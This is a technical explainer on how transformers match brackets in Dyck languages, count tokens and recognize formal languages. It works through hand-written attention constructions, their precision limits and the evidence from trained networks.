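# How transformers match brackets, count tokens and recognize formal languages

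## The tasks and the parts of a transformer that they use

Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers also train very small ones on exercises from theoretical computer science, such as matching brackets and counting tokens (the individual symbols of the input). A programmer can write a correct procedure for either exercise in a few lines, and a computer can check every answer. It is harder to determine how a trained network gets its answers, because training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, and no description of a procedure. Researchers therefore combine proofs about what transformers can compute with experiments on what particular trained networks do.

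### Brackets, depth and the stack

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The Dyck languages, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, are sets of correctly nested bracket strings. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket. It contains "()" and "(())()" but not "(()" or "())(".

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines Dyck-1 as the set of bracket strings in which every prefix (initial stretch) has at least as many opening as closing brackets, and the whole string has equally many of each. The string "(()" meets the prefix condition but has one opening bracket too many. The string "())(" has two of each but fails the prefix condition, because its first three symbols include one opening bracket and two closing ones.

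The depth at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets read so far minus the number of closing brackets. In "(())()", the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. A string belongs to Dyck-1 exactly when its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero, so a machine that reads from left to right needs only one counter to check it.

Dyck-k has k types of bracket, and from two types upwards the counter fails. The string "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not, yet the depth runs 1, 2, 1, 0 in both. A separate counter for each type does no better, as the invalid string shows:

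| Read so far | Depth | Round brackets open | Square brackets open | Stack, top at the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 1 | 0 | ( |
| ([ | 2 | 1 | 1 | ([ |
| ([) | 1 | 0 | 1 | top is "[", so ")" does not match |
| ([)] | 0 | 0 | 0 | already rejected |

No count in the table goes negative and all of them end at zero, but the brackets close in the wrong order. To detect this, a machine has to store the open brackets in order. It can do so with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. Each opening bracket goes on top, and each closing bracket removes the top item, which must be of the same type. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduces depth as the size of this stack.

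A short grammar generates the same strings. A correct string is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a correct string, the matching closing bracket and another correct string. The Dyck languages are important in theory because of this recursion. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every context-free language (every language with a grammar of this general kind) can be obtained from some Dyck-k by intersecting it with a regular language and then applying a symbol-by-symbol substitution.

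A regular language is one that a machine with a finite number of memory states can recognize. Dyck-k is not regular, because its stack can grow without limit. Limiting the depth to D gives the bounded language Dyck-(k,D), which is regular. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 3, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stack contents, so 15 states plus a rejecting state are enough. Yao and colleagues argue that the bounded version is the better model of human language, since clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

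### What the network has to output

Bracket experiments use two main tasks. In recognition, the network reads a whole string and classifies it as valid or invalid. Theorems about formal languages mostly concern this task, but Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that many experiments meant to test those theorems measure something else. Recognition has practical drawbacks. It provides only one bit of feedback per string, and it requires invalid examples that aren't too easy to detect. A random row of brackets is usually wrong in an obvious way, so Butoi and colleagues made about half of their invalid candidates by applying a few random insertions, deletions or replacements to valid strings.

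The other task is to predict the next bracket, as a language model predicts the next word. The network reads a prefix and outputs a probability for each symbol that might follow. After "[(" in Dyck-2, the next symbol can be "(", "[" or ")", and the prefix doesn't determine which. But if the next symbol is a closing bracket, it must be ")". In the bounded languages, a string that continues must open a bracket at depth 0 and close one at depth D.

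Yao and colleagues count a network as generating a language if there is some threshold ε > 0 such that the strings of the language are exactly those in which every symbol receives a probability of at least ε. The network only has to separate legal from illegal continuations, and its probabilities may otherwise be far from the true ones. Some experimenters train on that separation directly by having the network mark every symbol as a legal or illegal continuation. Butoi and colleagues point out that these labels hold more information than the training strings, because they also cover continuations that never occur in those strings.

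Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that one can convert any network that generates a language in this sense into a recognizer. But training results on one task may not hold for the other. For example, Butoi and colleagues trained transformers to recognize Even Pairs, the language of strings of 0s and 1s that begin and end with the same symbol. The transformers averaged 0.99 accuracy and beat both types of recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. Delétang and colleagues (2023), who had trained networks to output strings, had found the opposite ranking. The two studies also used different network designs, so the change of task may not explain the whole reversal.

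The standard counting exercise is the histogram task, in which the network outputs, for every token in a sequence, how often that token occurs in the whole sequence. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) gives the example [A, B, D, D, B, B], whose correct output is [1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3]. The network has to compare tokens to find which are the same, then aggregate the results into a number. Order doesn't affect the counts, so shuffling the input just shuffles the correct output in the same way. Bracket matching does depend on order, since "[()]" and "([)]" contain the same four tokens but only the first is correctly nested.

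### Inside a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It looks up a token embedding, which is the same at every position, and in most designs adds a position embedding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. The original transformer built position embeddings from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Yao and colleagues instead used a single number, the position i divided by the sequence length n. Behrens and colleagues left out position information because the histogram task doesn't require it.

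The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each part adds its result to the vector at each position rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Anything an early layer writes into unused components of the vector therefore remains available to every later layer. Yang and colleagues compare a hand-built transformer to a simple program in which each line sets a new variable and can use all the earlier ones.

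Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. At every position i, weight matrices turn the current vector into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head (one such attention unit) then computes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The score sᵢⱼ is high when the query at i and the key at j point in similar directions. The middle line, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output cᵢ is thus a weighted average of the values, and the network adds it to the residual stream at position i. A layer can have several heads with separate matrices, whose outputs it adds together.

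In the string "(()", each opening bracket has the value +1 and the closing bracket has the value −1. If the scores at the third position are 0.69, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 2, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. If all three scores are equal, each weight is one third and the output is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, which is the depth, 1, divided by the number of positions, 3. Hand-written counting algorithms start from this kind of uniform attention.

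If the first score rises to 10, the first position takes more than 99.9% of the weight, so the head nearly copies that position's value. Theorists often idealize this case as hard attention, in which the highest-scoring position or positions take all the weight. In "(()", the first bracket is the most recent one still open, so it is on top of the stack. Attention to this bracket is stack-like, and it gives the network the type of closing bracket needed to match it.

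A mask determines which positions enter the average. A causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Next-bracket prediction needs a causal mask because the network could otherwise copy the answer from its input. Without a mask, attention is bidirectional, and every position receives information from the whole sequence. The histogram task needs bidirectional attention. In the example above, the first B is the second token, and its correct count of 3 includes two Bs at the end of the sequence. Recognition works with or without a causal mask, because the last position receives information from the entire string either way, and a classifier can use the output at that position.

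The feed-forward part, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, adds constants, replaces every negative entry with zero (the ReLU function, max(0, x)), multiplies by a second matrix and adds further constants. ReLU lets the MLP respond differently to positive and negative values. For instance, a unit that computes ReLU(−x) detects when x has dropped below zero, because its output is positive when x is negative and zero otherwise.

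Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Learned parameters can then scale and shift the result. The vector (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), and so does (0.03, 0.01). The operation discards overall size and magnifies small differences, which matters for long strings, where one bracket barely changes an average. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. This limits the magnification, and some proofs depend on whether the constant is included.

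Many experiments also place a start token, often written BOS or [BEGIN], before the input. It is not a bracket and doesn't need to be counted, so attention can fall on it when no other token is relevant. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) interprets it as a way to represent an empty stack. The start token also helps with counting. Attention weights sum to one, so an average over two identical tokens equals an average over three. Adding a start token with a different value makes the average depend on the count, because the start token's share shrinks as the number of identical tokens grows.

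After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vectors into outputs. The output is a single score for recognition, a probability for each symbol in next-bracket prediction, or a count at every position in the histogram task.

### Three questions about one network

Exact tasks make it easier to show that a claimed explanation of a network is wrong. An experimenter can generate as many new strings as needed, control their depth and length, and compare the network's internal quantities with those a known algorithm would compute. Controlling length is especially useful because infinitely many rules fit a finite training set but give different answers on longer inputs. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, chose bounded Dyck languages partly because they could mathematically characterize the set of networks that solve them, which nobody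 can do for English. Bracket languages share nesting and long-range dependencies with English and program code. The resemblance is limited, and Butoi and colleagues leave open why transformers perform so much better on natural language than on formal languages.

Two questions about these networks are easy to confuse. The first, a question of expressivity, is whether any setting of a transformer's weights solves the task. A construction, which is a set of weights written by hand with a proof that they work, shows that such a setting exists. The second is whether training finds such a setting, which it may not do even when one exists.

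Yao and colleagues proved that transformers can recognize every bounded Dyck language, but trained transformers have made errors on one of them, Dyck-(2,3). Butoi and colleagues trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The best of 40 training runs reached an accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give about 0.5, while the best recurrent networks reached 0.98 and 1.00. The transformer had the most trouble with invalid strings one or two edits away from a valid one. Butoi and colleagues used sine and cosine position embeddings, which had also given Yao and colleagues poor results beyond the training lengths. Yao and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy on longer inputs when they used i/n instead, so the results from Butoi and colleagues do not show that training always falls short.

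High accuracy doesn't show which solution a transformer learned, because different internal procedures can produce the same answers. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but the models' attention was mostly not stack-like. Behrens and colleagues identified two counting strategies for the histogram task, and small changes in architecture determined which of them a network could use.

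Researchers study what transformers can do through constructions and impossibility proofs, and what they learn by measuring accuracy on longer strings. To find out which solution a network has learned, they have examined its attention maps and have trained probes, which are simple models that predict a quantity such as nesting depth from the network's internal vectors. They have also removed or altered parts of a network and observed how its output changed, and some have tried to replace the whole network with a short program.

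## Hand-written algorithms for counting and for one type of bracket

To recognize Dyck-1, a network has to track one number, the depth. An ordinary program would keep the depth in a variable and update it at every bracket. Within a layer, a transformer has no variable that passes from one position to the next, so each position must compute its depth from all the brackets up to that point. Attention can do this in one step, but it returns an average instead of a total, so much of the effort in the hand-written algorithms goes into handling the division by the number of positions.

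### Counting by averaging

Suppose that a head's key matrix contains only zeros. Every score is then 0, and softmax gives all visible positions the same weight. With a causal mask, position t sees t positions, so each weight is 1/t. If the value v is +1 at "(" and −1 at ")", the head outputs

aₜ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ) / t = depthₜ / t

because the sum of the values is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, built their Dyck-1 construction on this head. Without the mask, every position would receive the same number, the final depth divided by the length of the string. The mask is what turns one total into a running count.

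Other values give other counts. A value of 1 for one chosen token and 0 for the rest gives that token's share of the sequence. The histogram task needs more than this, because the token to count changes from position to position. Bhattamishra and colleagues also handle Boolean expressions in which each operator comes before its arguments. An operator's value is its number of arguments minus one, so a constant, which has no arguments, gets −1. The running total plus one is then the number of arguments still missing.

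Dividing by t doesn't change the sign of the depth, so the next MLP can determine whether the depth is positive, zero or negative. It can also compare two counts at the same position, since both have the same denominator. The sign of the depth is nearly all a network needs for next-bracket prediction in Dyck-1, because "(" is always legal and ")" is legal exactly when the depth is positive.

The average alone doesn't determine the exact depth. An average of 0.1 can mean a depth of 2 after 20 brackets or a depth of 10 after 100. So in a bounded language, the average doesn't show whether the depth limit has been reached. A later layer also can't use the averages to compare the depths at two positions, because the averages have different denominators.

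No choice of values removes the division for every input length, because a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest inputs, while depth can grow without limit. Yang and colleagues cite a more general result that if the position embeddings are bounded, all the numbers inside a given transformer stay below some fixed bound, however long the input. Constructions therefore usually store a count C as C/t, or as C/n for an input of length n.

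### Recovering the exact depth

A start token supplies the missing t. Put one before the brackets, so that position t now averages over t + 1 tokens, and give the values two components. A bracket has ±1 in the first and 0 in the second, and the start token has 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The head then outputs the pair

(depthₜ / (t + 1), 1 / (t + 1))

whose second entry is the start token's share of the attention. Any test of depth against a constant is now within reach of an MLP with fixed weights. For example, the depth is at least 3 exactly when the first entry minus three times the second is not negative. The network never has to write down the depth itself.

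*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) states a theorem that the first layer of a causal transformer with a start token and no position embeddings can recover the absolute position t. Attention yields 1/t, and the MLP must convert this to t. A ReLU MLP computes a piecewise linear function, and each piece meets the curve of t against 1/t in at most two points. The conversion can therefore be exact only up to some maximum length, and a higher maximum requires more hidden units.

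The reciprocal is also a poor way to identify a position, because neighbouring positions near t = 1000 differ by only about one millionth in 1/t, which makes it hard for a head to single one out. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) describes this information as weaker than what position embeddings provide. In its experiments, transformers without position embeddings did badly on a task that requires finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it, despite an extensive search over training settings. The reciprocal is enough for counting brackets, which requires no such lookup.

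Yang and colleagues also derive 1/t without a start token, using a position embedding that alternates between −1 and +1. A head with uniform attention averages the negated embeddings, which gives 1 at the first position and at most 1/3 everywhere else. An MLP can use that gap to mark the first position, and averaging the mark in another layer gives 1/t.

With the depth and the constant 1 side by side, both divided by the same number, layer normalization can remove the division. Yang and colleagues describe a vector that holds each quantity together with its negative. For depth x, and with the start token included in the average, it is

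(x, 1, −x, −1) / (t + 1)

The mean of the four entries is zero, and their standard deviation is √((x² + 1)/2) / (t + 1). Dividing by the standard deviation cancels t + 1 and leaves

√(2 / (x² + 1)) · (x, 1, −x, −1)

A depth of 3 becomes roughly (1.34, 0.45, −1.34, −0.45) whether it occurs after 9 brackets or 999. The vectors for depths 1 and 2 are clearly different, but those for depths 10 and 11 differ only in the second decimal place, so the normalized vectors work best for languages of limited depth. Wen and colleagues use the same pair of depth and constant, up to a common factor, in the first layer of a two-layer network that generates Dyck strings.

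The cancellation is exact only if layer normalization adds no small constant to the variance. Standard layer normalization also covers the whole residual stream, so unrelated entries would change the scale. Yang and colleagues avoid this by slightly changing the architecture, adding a linear map that sets the other entries to zero before the normalization.

### A recognizer for Dyck-1

Recognizing Dyck-1 only requires checking whether values are positive, negative or zero, so the recognizer doesn't need position embeddings, a start token or layer normalization. Yang and colleagues describe it as a two-layer network with four numbers at each position. The first is the bracket's value, +1 or −1, and the other three start at zero.

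The first attention layer writes the average aₜ = depthₜ / t into the second place. The MLP then computes a flag,

fₜ = ReLU(−aₜ)

which is positive only where the depth is negative, and writes it into the third place. The second attention layer is again uniform and causal. It averages the flags up to each position,

eₜ = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₜ) / t

and writes the result into the fourth place. The second MLP has nothing to do.

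The last position, n, now holds everything needed for the decision. Flags are never negative, so they cannot cancel one another, and eₙ is zero only if every flag was zero. The average aₙ is zero only if the final depth is zero. A string therefore belongs to Dyck-1 exactly when aₙ = 0 and eₙ = 0. Wang, Wang and Kang (2026) write out this proof in *An Algebra of Transformers* for nonempty strings, since the empty string has no last position to inspect. They also describe the network in a formal algebra of abstract actions, but it is the numerical argument that proves the criterion correct.

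The invalid string "())(" produces these numbers:

| Position | Bracket | Depth | Average aₜ | Flag fₜ | Average of flags eₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ) | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 4 | ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |

The last position holds a₄ = 0 and e₄ = 1/12. The counts balance, but e₄ is nonzero because of the flag raised at position 3, so the string is invalid. The string "(()" has depths 1, 2 and 1, so it raises no flag, but its final average of 1/3 shows that one bracket is still open.

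The algorithm uses a second layer because the depth can dip below zero and recover, and the average at the last position doesn't show that dip. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that one layer cannot recognize the Dyck languages unless its size grows with the input.

In the original version, Bhattamishra and colleagues use two numbers per bracket type, (+1, −1) for an opening bracket and (−1, +1) for a closing one. After averaging and ReLU, the first number is positive if there have been more opening brackets so far, and the second is positive if there have been more closing brackets. In a valid string, the second number is always zero and both are zero at the end, which an additional layer can check. With k such pairs, the same network can track k types of bracket, but it checks each type separately and so would accept "([)]".

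Some evidence suggests that training leads to similar averages. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer networks on 20 types of bracket and found that the first layer's broad attention resembled a hand-written depth calculation. Yang and colleagues state that transformers learn to simulate the Dyck-1 algorithm. They cite Bhattamishra and colleagues, who claim only that what the trained networks learned correlates strongly with the construction.

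### Long strings and the zero check

The proof that the recognizer works compares two numbers with exactly zero, but in practice those numbers can be extremely small without being zero. If the average includes a start token, a depth of 1 appears as 0.1 after 9 brackets and as 0.001 after 999. The second value is a hundred times smaller because attention is spread over a hundred times as many tokens.

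The flags shrink twice. A depth of −1 at position t produces a flag of only 1/t, and the second layer then divides this by the string's length. For example, if ")(" is appended to a valid string "()()…()" to give a total length of n, the only flag is at position n − 1, and the final value is 1/(n(n − 1)). Whoever reads the network's output has to distinguish this value from zero, and it is 1/12 for a string of four brackets but about one millionth for a string of 1000.

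Storing such numbers is the easier part of the problem. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that with r bits of precision, the averages remain usable up to lengths exponential in r, so ten extra bits extend the range about a thousandfold. The double division in the flags roughly doubles the bits needed.

Turning a tiny number into a clear yes or no is harder. An MLP with ReLU units computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues approximate the test for zero with a triangular spike,

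EqZero(x) = (ReLU(x + ε) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − ε)) / ε

which equals 1 at x = 0 and falls to 0 at a distance ε on either side. Between those points the answer is neither yes nor no. With ε = 0.01, the test is reliable for strings of up to 100 brackets, because a nonzero final average is then at least 0.01 in size. A string of 1000 brackets that ends at depth 2 has an average of 0.002, and the test returns 0.8, close to a yes.

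To handle strings of length n correctly, Yang and colleagues set ε to 1/n for the final depth and to 1/n² for the flags, where they use a similar ramp instead of a spike. Each function has slope 1/ε, so at length 1000 the MLP needs slopes of a thousand and a million. If the arithmetic rounds every value below ε to zero, a test becomes an exact step. But the same rounding would erase real violations in strings so long that the values marking those violations fall below ε.

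The recognizer therefore has two versions. In the uniform version, the weights are the same for all lengths. The network outputs the pair (aₙ, eₙ), and something outside it checks whether both are zero. In the nonuniform version, an additional layer performs the checks and outputs a single 0 or 1, but its weights depend on a maximum length N. The network handles every string up to length N but may fail on longer ones. Yang and colleagues note that theorists often prefer uniform constructions because they describe a single model that can take inputs of any length.

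Letting the weights depend on the length in any way at all also creates a logical problem. A designer could take a question that no program can decide and store the answer for each length in the network for that length. The family of networks would then "solve" it. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend limits on how hard the weights may be to compute. The Dyck-1 recognizer easily stays within any sensible limit because its length-dependent weights are simple functions of N. Its main drawback is that it can only judge strings up to a maximum length.

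With layer normalization, a transformer can have both fixed weights and a definite answer. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) defines C-RASP, a small programming language built on counting, and proves that its programs translate into transformers with softmax attention, no position embeddings and no limit on input length. The paper's seven-line program for Dyck-1 counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, marks a violation wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and counts the violations. It accepts if there are no violations and the two bracket counts are equal at the end.

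The translated network stores each count as C/(t + 1), with a start token included in the average, and stores every number with its negative so that layer normalization only rescales the vector. To compare two counts, the network subtracts one from the other and enlarges the difference. Suppose the test is whether the depth is at least zero after 999 brackets. Adding one half to the depth keeps the result away from zero, so depths of 0 and −1 appear as +0.0005 and −0.0005. An MLP can clip larger values to the same size, using the start token's share of the average to set the cutoff, and layer normalization then scales everything to +1 or −1. Because layer normalization applies to the whole vector, all its entries must be clipped first. Clipping can overwrite stored counts, which Yang and Chiang accept, but the true-or-false values survive.

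The violation marks are now at full size before the second average, so a single violation contributes about 1/n to that average instead of 1/n², and another normalization can enlarge this value. But this method also relies on layer normalization without the small added constant. With a constant of 0.00001, the normalization would raise 0.0005 to only about 0.16, and the output would shrink further in longer strings.

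## Hand-written algorithms for several bracket types at limited depth

Depth is enough for Dyck-1. With several types of bracket, a network that predicts the next closing bracket also has to find the last unclosed bracket and copy its type. That bracket can be far away. In "[()()()", it is at the start, and any number of further round pairs could follow.

### Finding the open bracket by its depth

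A transformer has no stack, but an attention head can copy from any earlier bracket that its scores single out. Depth lets it single out the last unclosed bracket. If the current depth is d, that bracket raised the depth to d. Every bracket opened after it has since been closed and must have raised the depth to at least d + 1. The head therefore needs to attend to the latest opening bracket that raised the depth to d.

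For the prefix "([()]", this rule gives:

| Position | Bracket | Depth | Latest opening bracket at that depth | Legal closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | "(" at position 1 | ) |
| 2 | [ | 2 | "[" at position 2 | ] |
| 3 | ( | 3 | "(" at position 3 | ) |
| 4 | ) | 2 | "[" at position 2 | ] |
| 5 | ] | 1 | "(" at position 1 | ) |

The word "latest" is essential. In "[](", the depths are 1, 0 and 1, so "[" and "(" are both opening brackets at the current depth. Its later position is the only way to tell that "(" is the one still open.

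Without a limit on depth, longer strings can contain more depths, and the network has to distinguish them all using numbers within a fixed range. With a maximum depth of D, there are only D + 1 depths, so the gaps between the numbers that represent them can stay the same for strings of any length. The limit also helps a second strategy, which removes matched pairs from the inside out, because it needs one round for each level of nesting. Yao and colleagues used the first strategy to construct a two-layer network that generates Dyck-(k,D) and the second to construct a network with D + 1 layers that recognizes it.

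### The two-layer generator

The vector at each position i initially holds the bracket's type in about log₂ k binary digits, a bit o that is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, and the position as i/n. Two more entries will hold the depth. The first layer uses uniform averaging, as in Dyck-1, to compute the depth dᵢ divided by i.

The second layer can't compare these averages between positions, and even the exact depths would make poor queries and keys. Attention multiplies them, and the product of two depths is largest for the deepest key, not for the key with the same depth. Yao and colleagues therefore turn each depth into a direction in the plane, with the angle

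θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d))

and store the vector (cos θ, sin θ). The product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if the depths are the same and is less than 1 − 1/(10D²) if they differ. For D = 3, the depths 0 to 4 have angles of about 0°, 14°, 34°, 56° and 76°.

Layer normalization produces these vectors by rescaling the pair (D + 2 − d, d)/i, which already points in the right direction. This removes the division by i, as it did for the pair of depth and constant 1 described earlier. The MLP sets the other entries to zero before normalization, and the residual connection restores them afterward. Computing (D + 2)/i also requires 1/i, which Yao and colleagues take from an additional attention head or position embedding.

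Pairing the depth d with D + 2 − d instead of the constant 1 spreads the depths more evenly. When D = 10, for example, depths 10 and 11 are about six degrees apart instead of half a degree.

In the second layer, position i gives each position j up to and including itself the score

sᵢⱼ = 20D² · cos(θ(dᵢ) − θ(dⱼ)) + j/n + 2oⱼ

The factor 20D² makes any difference in depth cost at least 2 points. The last term gives opening brackets a bonus of 2, and j/n, which is never more than 1, favours later positions. An opening bracket at the right depth scores more than 20D² + 2, while every other bracket scores at most 20D² + 1. For the last position of "([()]", with D = 3 and n = 5, the scores are:

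| Position | Bracket | Depth | Depth term | j/n | Opening bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 180.0 | 0.2 | 2 | 182.2 |
| 2 | [ | 2 | 169.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 171.9 |
| 3 | ( | 3 | 133.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 135.8 |
| 4 | ) | 2 | 169.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 170.3 |
| 5 | ] | 1 | 180.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 181.0 |

The first bracket has the highest score, so the head copies its type, and the MLP marks ")" as the legal closing bracket. The MLP also allows any opening bracket, because the depth is still below 3.

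The tables leave out the start token, which Yao and colleagues count as an opening bracket. Counting it raises every depth by one, so the depths run from 1 to D + 1. When no real bracket is open, the head attends to the start token, and the MLP then allows the string to end.

In "[](", the two opening brackets have the same depth term and the same bonus. Their scores are 182.3 and 183.0, and the difference comes entirely from j/n. An ordinary softmax would give "(" only about 66% of the weight and "[" most of the rest. In a string of 1000 brackets, two such candidates can be two positions apart, so their scores differ by only 0.002 and softmax would split the weight almost evenly between them.

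Yao and colleagues therefore use hard attention for this head, although they call the generator a soft-attention network. Softmax can imitate hard attention if the scores are multiplied by a large enough factor. They give a factor of order n·log(nD) for the same replacement in their recognizer, so the weights of a softmax version would depend on the maximum length n.

With a third layer, the network can also decide whether a string is valid. For each closing bracket, it finds the matching opening bracket, whose depth is one more than the depth after the closing bracket. It checks that the two have the same type, flags any depth below 0 or above D, and collects the errors in the last layer.

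Yao and colleagues also extend the generator to unlimited depth by replacing D with n in the angle. The gap between neighbouring depths can then shrink to the order of 1/n², so the recency term has to shrink to j/n³ to avoid outweighing a difference in depth. The network also needs n as an input. Yao and colleagues doubt that training would produce this version in practice.

### Stack-like attention

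Attention is stack-like if each position puts nearly all its weight on the last bracket still open after that position, or on the start token if none is open. The term describes only where the attention falls, because the generator searches the whole prefix again at every position rather than adding items to a stack and removing them.

The idea came from trained networks. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* reported attention maps that were "compatible with a stack-based language recognizer". According to Yao and colleagues, whose construction came a year later, the second layer of a two-layer transformer in that study often had almost hard attention on the bracket at the top of the stack. Wen and colleagues later called this pattern "stack-like".

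Yao and colleagues use their generator to explain both these maps and why the pattern became less regular at greater depths. In their account, a depth embedding that works at any depth would be hard for a network to learn. But the construction only proves that a network with stack-like attention can solve the task, and the networks Wen and colleagues trained mostly solved it in other ways.

### Matching pairs from the inside out

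The recognizer matches brackets without computing depth. It repeatedly finds an opening bracket directly followed by a closing bracket of the same type, marks both as matched and ignores them from then on. In "[()]", the round brackets match first, which leaves "[" and "]" next to each other, so they can match in turn.

Each position stores its type, its opening bit, i/n, a match bit m and an error bit e. Both m and e start at 0. In each of the first D layers, one head copies the position's own vector, and two more heads use hard attention to find the nearest unmatched bracket on either side:

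- left: the position j < i with the highest j/n − mⱼ
- right: the position j > i with the highest 1 − j/n − mⱼ

A match lowers a bracket's score by one point, while position changes the score by less than one point, so every unmatched bracket scores higher than every matched one. The MLP then compares an opening bracket with its right neighbour and a closing bracket with its left neighbour. If the two form a pair of the same type, the match bit becomes 1. If they are an opening and a closing bracket of different types, the error bit becomes 1. If both are opening or both are closing, the bracket can only be matched in a later layer.

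Yao and colleagues' error rule, as printed, needs one more condition to work: only unmatched brackets can change their bits. Without it, the rule would reject the valid string "[()]". After the first layer has matched the round brackets, the nearest unmatched bracket to the right of "(" is "]", and the rule would count this as a type error.

Layer D + 1 checks the result. Each position's attention score is e + 1 − m, which is 0 for a correctly matched bracket and at least 1 for any other. The last position uses hard attention, so it attends to a faulty bracket if there is one. The signal from a single fault stays the same size however long the string is, whereas the averages in the Dyck-1 recognizer shrink with length.

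Yang and colleagues work through a simpler version for one type of bracket and a maximum depth of two. Each position holds the vector (o, 1, 0, 0, i/n), where o is now +1 or −1. The second entry is an active bit, which is 1 as long as the bracket is unmatched. The two zeros are workspace for the neighbours' types. For "(())(()())", the active bits change as follows:

| | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
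|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first round compares direct neighbours and matches three pairs. The second round matches the four brackets still active, "()()". The network accepts a string if every active bit ends at 0. Yang and colleagues call the first round's pairs "depth-1 matches", counting depth from the inside. The last pair of "(())()" is at the outermost level but still matches in round 1, because it has nothing inside it.

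For k types, Yang and colleagues let o range from −k to +k and repeat the search D times. Their version works without an error bit. In "([)]", the search never finds a partner of the same type for any bracket, so all four stay active and the network rejects the string.

Yang and colleagues print the attention score for the second round as j/n − (aⱼ − 1), where a is the active bit, but the first minus sign should be a plus. The printed formula adds a point to the score of each matched bracket instead of subtracting one. In the example above, the fourth bracket should attend to the first, but the printed formula gives the first three brackets scores of 0.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so attention would go to the third, which is already matched. With j/n + (aⱼ − 1), the scores are 0.1, −0.8 and −0.7, and attention goes to the first bracket.

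Wang and colleagues apply their algebra to this network and repeat the faulty score, although they correctly define the neighbours as the closest active brackets on each side. They prove that the network reads a string, outputs the final active bits and returns to waiting for input. The proof replaces every internal computation with a "silent" step and then deletes these steps, so it would work whichever sign the score had. They state the acceptance rule without proving it and leave the check for all zeros to something outside the network.

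The rule works because an opening bracket directly followed by a closing one of the same type is always a true pair, and removing it doesn't affect whether the rest is correctly nested. In a nonempty valid string, the deepest brackets all belong to such pairs, so removing every such pair at once lowers the maximum depth by exactly one. Two rounds therefore clear a string exactly when it is valid and at most two levels deep, and D rounds do the same for depth D.

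### Layers, memory and the depth limit

| | Generator | Recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | D + 1 |
| Numbers per token in each layer | O(log k) | O(log k) |
| Numbers per token in all layers | O(log k) | O(D log k) |
| Bits per number | O(log n) | O(log n) |
| Attention | uniform, then hard | hard in every layer |
| Direction | earlier positions only | both directions |
| Layer normalization | required | not required |
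| Where D enters | depth angles and score sizes | number of layers |

O(log k) means that the quantity grows at most in proportion to log k. With eight bracket types, encoding the type takes three numbers, and both constructions store seven numbers per token in each layer, apart from workspace. For D = 10, that makes 14 numbers over the generator's two layers and 77 over the recognizer's eleven. The generator needs larger scores in exchange for having fewer layers, since the factor 20D² is 180 for D = 3 and 2000 for D = 10.

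The recognizer can also generate strings, using only D layers. Yao and colleagues add a placeholder token at the end of the prefix and use its attention to find the last unmatched opening bracket. But the network attends in both directions, so each new bracket can change the match bits of earlier ones. The network therefore has to process the whole prefix again for every prediction. The separate generator uses a causal mask, so it can reuse its earlier results, as ordinary language models do.

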